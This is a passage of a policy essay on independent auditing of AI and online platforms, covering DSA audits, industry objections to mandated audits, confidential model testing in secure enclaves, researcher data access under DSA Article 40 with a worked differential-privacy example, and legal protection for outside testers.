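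Platforms commission these audits, though the DSA calls them independent. In a joint statement, *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics warn of "audit-washing", in which a platform uses an audit to look accountable without receiving serious scrutiny. They also fear audit capture and expect the work to favour the "Big Four" accounting firms, which they say often lack expertise in human rights.

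Their statement responded to a draft of the EU's detailed audit rules, so it is a prediction based on incentives and the record of financial auditing. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics also have an interest in the outcome, because they carry out uncommissioned audits and asked for groups like theirs to have funding that doesn't depend on platforms. But several of their proposals would be useful whoever did the auditing, such as having auditors consider evidence from outside researchers and having someone check whether a platform's redactions to the published report were justified.

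The DSA requires platforms to assess broad harms, such as damage to democratic processes, but doesn't prescribe a method, so the firms that do the first audits will have a large say in what counts as a good assessment. Terzis and colleagues also worry that traditional auditors will standardise the work until it is much less ambitious, or weaken it through subcontracting and tight timelines.

There is a reasonable case for the big firms, though. An audit of a platform as large as YouTube needs lawyers, engineers, and people who understand elections or public health, and few small auditors could supply them all. A large firm is also less likely to depend on a single client. Accounting firms are already bound by enforceable professional rules. BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability* (2024) notes that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects auditors' work and can discipline them, and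 that professional standards require accountants to keep clients' information confidential.

But that supervision applies to financial audits, and an inspector who knows how to review a balance sheet may not recognise a poor test of a recommendation algorithm. PwC also missed the violations that Raji and colleagues describe despite being supervised. The big firms' experience would be more useful if a regulator inspected their algorithm audits as well.

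### Are audit mandates premature?

BSA, which represents software companies including Microsoft and Oracle, opposes mandatory outside audits for now. Kate Goodloe, one of its managing directors, sat on the same panel as Chowdhury at a House hearing in December 2023. Chowdhury asked Congress to develop an independent community of auditors by giving them secure access to models. Goodloe (2023), in *Testimony of Kate Goodloe*, asked Congress to require companies to run risk management programmes, assess their high-risk AI every year and certify publicly that they had done so. She did not object to outside audits, either in writing or at the hearing.

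In June 2023, BSA also told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, that there was no clear way to ensure auditors were qualified, and that companies could pick auditors according to their own preferred criteria, methods and scope, which made the results less reliable. BSA concluded that lawmakers should wait, but Chowdhury, who had made much the same complaints in 2021, concluded that the profession needed building up.

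Other industry groups agreed with BSA, including TechNet, a technology lobby group whose members thought it "premature" to mandate independent audits, according to NTIA's *Required Evaluations*. NTIA acknowledged that the lack of agreed technical standards was a barrier, and that companies' internal evaluations were in practice more mature than independent ones. It still decided in March 2024 that the government should require independent audits of high-risk AI, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high-risk AI audits* (2024).

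By October 2024, BSA had set out a fuller version of the argument, saying that lawmakers should not require outside audits until there are international standards to audit against. It also said that audits expose confidential information and burden small companies most. It prefers that companies write internal impact assessments, which a regulator can request during an investigation.

New York's experience partly supports BSA's position. Clearer standards would have stopped auditors from using random numbers and from disagreeing about the comparison group. But an international standard for auditing AI would not have changed the causes of the law's worst failures. Employers could decide that the law didn't apply to them, publishing a bad result increased their legal risk, and the city hardly checked whether they complied.

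BSA's alternative would probably have the same problems. A company would still judge its own system, and the public would see even less. The alternative also depends on regulators knowing when to ask. New York's regulator found one problem where the Comptroller's team found 17, and much of what it had to check was supposed to be on public websites. The regulator would be unlikely to do better with private documents.

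The objection about small companies is easier to meet, because lawmakers can exempt them, as the DSA does.

Confidentiality is a harder problem, but a 2026 experiment suggests it is at least partly solvable. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage of *Frontier AI Auditing*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both sides first approved the code that would run. Google's model and AVERI's questions then went, encrypted, into a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that neither side could look inside. This kept the questions hidden from Google and the model's internal workings hidden from AVERI.

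The method isn't yet independent of Google. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, Google's services signed the report verifying the set-up, and AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code. The test protected both sides' secrets, but outsiders still can't learn from it how safe the model is, because Google got a confidential report and the public got no safety score.

### Audits of AI developers

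Lawmakers have started to require audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Illinois's governor signed one such law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. MINT Research reports that from 1 January 2028 the law will require these developers, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, to commission an independent compliance audit every year and publish a summary of it.

This avoids one of New York's mistakes, since a company can't easily dispute whether its revenue is above $500 million, though it might still dispute whether its models are advanced enough to count. But the developer commissions the auditor, as platforms do under the DSA, and the public sees only a summary. Brundage has suggested a rule that companies "can pay but not select" their auditors, which would solve much of the problem with developers commissioning their own audits.

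A compliance audit can also establish only whether a developer followed the procedures the law requires. A developer could follow them all and still release a dangerous model, so someone has to test the model itself to judge it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) comes closer to requiring that. According to MINT Research, AVERI notes that companies that sign the code must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time. "Adequate" could mean anything from a few days with the public version of a model to months with an unreleased one. If the developer decides what is adequate, these evaluators may be little better off than those who rely on companies' voluntary agreements.

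The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill before Congress that OpenAI supports, would similarly place outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. Miranda Bogen, who led responsible-AI strategy at Meta and now directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, questions what would happen when evaluators find a problem. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she said in September, citing the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

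Bogen also co-wrote a paper that month warning that audit rules could become "regulatory moats", which protect large companies by making it expensive for smaller ones to compete. The paper notes that the industry's proposals deal mostly with catastrophic risks, so audits designed around them may miss harms to civil rights. The bias New York tried to measure is one such harm.

Her main point seems right, judging by New York's Local Law 144. An employer can commission an audit, publish an impact ratio of 0.60 and keep using the software without breaking the law. The law's supporters hoped job seekers would avoid such employers, or the threat of a federal case would push employers towards fairer software. But trained students usually couldn't find the reports in half an hour, and the threat of a case gives employers a reason not to publish. A law could instead require an employer with a low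 ratio to investigate the cause and, if there is no good justification, fix the software or stop using it.

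## What can outside researchers see, and does EU law give them enough?

Chowdhury asked Congress in June 2023 to open AI models to independent researchers, and cited Article 40 of the DSA as a standard to match. She told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that the article "creates this sort of access for Europeans".

That overstated what the law offered. Article 40 covers very large online platforms and search engines, not AI models as such. A researcher can use it to study what a social network recommends to teenagers, but not to test a language model that a company sells to hospitals. The part that opens companies' internal records also couldn't be used yet. It depended on a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in July 2025 and that took effect on 29 October 2025, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs*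 (2025).

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. At a conference in September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said it received this label because ChatGPT now includes search functions and the DSA has no category for large AI services, according to the notes in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Researchers can therefore ask OpenAI for data about ChatGPT. But designation depends on the number of users in the EU, so researchers can't use the DSA to request data about a model that its developer hasn't released, however capable it is.

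### Public and non-public data

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to platform data. Under paragraph 12, they can get data already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. They apply directly to the platform, which must respond without undue delay and provide real-time data where technically possible. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what they need to study systemic risks in the EU. Universities and nonprofit groups can both qualify.

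Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, which only vetted researchers can use. They must meet the same conditions, and must also belong to a research institution and promise to publish their results free of charge. A Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that enforces the DSA, decides whether they qualify. Weller suggested that such data might include profiles of individual users, the flags a platform puts on harmful posts, and the results of its A/B tests, which show two groups of users different versions of a feature.

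Both routes replace access that companies used to give voluntarily and could withdraw. Twitter ended academics' free access to its data interface in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Article 40 also has a public authority decide which outsiders to trust with non-public data, a question Chowdhury left open. The conditions are strict enough that the for-profit company she now runs would probably fail them because of its commercial interests. Journalists and campaigners may also need to partner with a research institution to get non-public data.

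### From application to access

Suppose researchers at a Dutch university suspect that a video platform's recommender shows more and more self-harm content to teenagers who watch one such video to the end. The platform has its EU base in Ireland. The team could learn from public data which videos exist and how many views they have, but not which users the recommender showed them to, so it needs the paragraph 4 route.

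The team starts with the platform's data catalogue, a list of the kinds of data the platform holds. The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and the team can ask for data that isn't in it. They request records of which videos the platform recommended to users aged 13 to 17 over six months, with the users' names removed. They tie the request to two of the DSA's systemic risks, the protection of minors and harm to mental well-being, and explain how they will protect the data.

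The team applies through an online portal to either the Dutch or the Irish Coordinator. The Dutch Coordinator would write an initial assessment and pass the file to Ireland, because the Coordinator in the platform's home country always makes the decision. The Irish Coordinator then has 80 working days, about four months, to send the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or tell the team why it won't. It can extend this deadline if it gives reasons and a new date.

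The reasoned request also sets out how the team will get access. The platform might send ordinary data as a file, but for records of children's viewing, the Coordinator would more likely require a secure processing environment, run by the platform or a third party, where the team can analyse the data without receiving a copy.

The platform then has 15 days under the DSA to ask for changes to the request, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. If it argues that the records would reveal how its recommender works, the Coordinator doesn't have to drop the request. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, commercial considerations are a reason to change the means of access, for example by tightening security, but don't automatically justify refusal. The platform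 can also propose mediation, but the Coordinator can decline to take part and keeps the final decision.

If the request succeeds, the team logs in and analyzes the data with software of its choice, which the platform shouldn't restrict. The portal publishes an overview of the request, so other researchers can see what the Coordinator approved.

Even then, the team might not get a clear answer. Teenagers who finish a self-harm video may already have been looking for such material, so the recommender could be responding to their interest rather than increasing it. Twitter's researchers got around this kind of problem with a control group, whose records Article 40 could have made available to outsiders. If the video platform has a similar group, the team can ask for its records. If it doesn't, Article 40 doesn't oblige the platform to run an experiment with one.

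### Can technology answer the companies' objections?

While the EU was drafting these rules, platforms argued that the data was highly sensitive and that researchers might handle it negligently. Weller pointed out that the same platforms regularly sell data. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a record of which children watched self-harm videos is more sensitive than most of what platforms sell. The concern about researchers also has a precedent, since the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic.

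Chowdhury's reply, as she told Congress, was that privacy-enhancing technologies had largely dealt with such concerns. Two of these technologies matter most here.

The first is remote analysis, in which researchers write their code using made-up data with the same structure as the real records. The company checks the code, runs it on the real data inside its own systems, and sends back only the results. The researchers never have a copy of the real data, which removes most of the risk that they will lose or misuse it.

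Results can still give people away. If a table shows that one 14-year-old in a small town watched self-harm videos, classmates may be able to guess who it was. Differential privacy, the second technology, limits this risk by adding random noise to each result. A method $M$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results $S$,

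$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values giving more privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, including one teenager's data can make any result at most about 1.65 times as likely, so nobody can infer much about that teenager from the result.

For a simple count, the usual method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks sharply at zero. Its standard deviation is

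$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2} \, \Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\Delta$ is the most that one person can change the count. If the team is counting teenagers, $\Delta$ is 1 and the standard deviation is about 2.8. The published figure will be within 6 of the true one about 95% of the time. A true count of 1,000 would therefore usually come out between 994 and 1,006, which is as good as exact, but a true count of 10 could easily come out as 5 or 15.

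Counting videos instead of teenagers requires much more noise. If one teenager can contribute up to 50 views, $\Delta$ is 50 and the standard deviation rises to about 141, which would make even a total of 1,000 very imprecise. Asking more questions also increases the noise, because each answer reveals a little more. If the team has to split the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 equally among ten counts of teenagers, the standard deviation of each rises to about 28.

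So Chowdhury's reply works well for broad questions, such as whether the recommender shows self-harm videos to more teenagers than adults. It works less well for rare harms and small groups, which self-harm researchers often care about, and it doesn't help researchers who need to read individual posts. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) notes that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and argues that platforms exploit this by narrowing the word to aggregated, anonymised, predefined datasets. A company could use privacy technology for the same purpose, by providing only noisy totals and presenting them as data access.

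Remote analysis also doesn't settle who approves the questions. A company that checks researchers' code could reject an awkward query on privacy grounds, and the researchers would have to trust that the records were complete. It also protects trade secrets only partly, since enough accurate answers about what a recommender shows to whom would reveal something about how it works. A neutral body such as the Coordinator is needed to handle these problems.

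Twitter tried to put the idea into practice while Chowdhury led its ethics team. In May 2022 it announced a partnership with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for remote analysis, so that outsiders could study its algorithms without receiving users' data. The plan lost its main backers when the company dissolved the team after Musk's takeover. The Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and technology companies formed after the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, took up the approach and ran pilots with OpenMined at LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion. Such pilots can show that the software works on real recommender data, but they are weak evidence of how the method would work at a company that didn't want to be studied, because both companies had agreed to take part.

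### How Article 40 has worked so far

The route to non-public data has been very slow. By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained access, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). The official thought national regulators were getting closer after a difficult start. Four months later, Weller reported that still no requests had been approved.

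An application filed on the first day would have passed the 80-day mark by the end of February. Weller said that Coordinators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before they consider approval. Applicants also need detailed plans for managing the data and assessing the privacy risks, and a separate application for each platform they want to compare. The Irish Coordinator is responsible for most of the platforms, so a backlog there delays nearly all applicants. Weller described the data catalogues as superficial, which leaves applicants guessing what to ask for.

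Some of this caution is reasonable, since a leak from one of the first projects could discredit the whole scheme. But after nearly eleven months nobody had managed to use the right, so it is not yet much better than voluntary access.

Researchers have had more success with public data, though it depends heavily on the platform. X has rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. Figures like these may be skewed. The DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory's *DSA40 Data Access Tracker*, for example, relies on researchers to report the outcomes of their own requests, and those with a grievance may be more likely to do so. Approval also doesn't guarantee useful data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access.

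X is the only company the Commission has so far fined over researcher access in a final decision under the DSA. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined it €120 million for inadequate researcher access, misleading "verified" badges and a poor archive of advertisements. According to Pingen in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, X's terms banned researchers from scraping (automatically collecting public posts), and its application process created further obstacles.

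The fine led X to promise changes. Under a plan the Commission accepted in July 2026, X will screen researchers' applications faster, provide public data free of charge and stop using its terms to forbid eligible researchers from scraping. X has six months to do this and must then submit an outside audit of the results, so researchers' access will depend partly on that audit. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national Coordinators, considered the audit measures inadequate and therefore judged the whole plan insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

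X and Musk have also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the American government applied to join the case on their side (US Department of Justice, 2026, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*). US officials have called the DSA online censorship, and the department accused the Commission of overreaching to control American companies. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens, enforces them objectively and has plenty of evidence (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

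The researcher-access finding is hard to describe as censorship. Letting a university count posts doesn't remove any of them, and the research could equally show that a platform suppresses lawful speech. Critics could plausibly answer that studies of harmful content create pressure to take it down, but that is an objection to what regulators might do with the results, and it would apply equally to a platform's own research. According to Peers, nearly half of the companies with designated services are not American, which also weakens the complaint that the EU is singling out American firms.

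The European Commission opened a general evaluation of the DSA on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish it by November 2027. The provisions listed in its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* don't include researcher access, but the list isn't exhaustive and academics can send in evidence until 22 January.

### Testing without permission

People without official access to a system may still be able to test it from the outside, as the Twitter user who ran the 92 cropping trials did. In the United States the company might sue them, so Chowdhury wanted legal protection for such testers. That raises the question of who should qualify for it.

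At the 2023 hearing, Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, suggested a compromise in which non-commercial testers could register with the government instead of needing a licence. She had earlier sponsored a bill to loosen the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for non-commercial use, and said large vested interests had blocked it. Chowdhury called registration "a great start", provided someone checked that testers were non-commercial. Registration would help universities but leave out commercial auditors, and a curious user who notices something odd about a photo is unlikely to register before investigating.

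US copyright law is a separate obstacle because it restricts people from bypassing technical locks on software. It exempts good-faith security research, but testing for racial bias may not count, so Chowdhury wanted the protection to cover AI explicitly. In October 2024 the US government declined to add such an exemption. The Copyright Office's view was that researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over accounts and terms of service, which an exemption wouldn't change. That reasoning is hard on researchers, but the gap is real, because a company can stop a test without suing anyone by closing the tester's account.

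Two papers that Chowdhury co-wrote deal with AI models directly. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Chowdhury and others, sets out six requirements for outside scrutiny under the acronym ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. A searching attitude means looking for problems that nobody has listed in advance.

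By these criteria, Article 40 is a partial model at best. It gives researchers access to data and requires them to be independent, but it doesn't fund their research. Its procedure also makes exploratory research harder, because applicants have to say what data they need, and why, before they have seen any of it. That suits a team with a clear hypothesis about self-harm videos better than one trying to find out what a new chatbot gets wrong.

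*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and a large group that again includes Chowdhury, deals with how people who find flaws in AI systems can report them. Software companies have long had procedures for receiving reports of security holes, and often pay for them. The paper argues that AI developers lag far behind. It proposes a standard flaw report and rules of conduct for testers, so that a company can reproduce a problem and judge how serious it is. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw, not only security holes, and would promise legal protection to testers who follow the rules. The paper also proposes shared infrastructure for passing reports on, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's model.

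These proposals would help people whom Article 40 does not cover, including users who find a fault by accident. Developers could also adopt them immediately, without waiting for a new law. But a company can narrow or withdraw a voluntary promise, as Twitter did when it ended free access to its data. A tester who finds something embarrassing to the company would be safer with legal protection. Protecting testers also would not give them access to a company's internal records, so answering questions like the one about teenagers and self-harm videos would still require something like Article 40.
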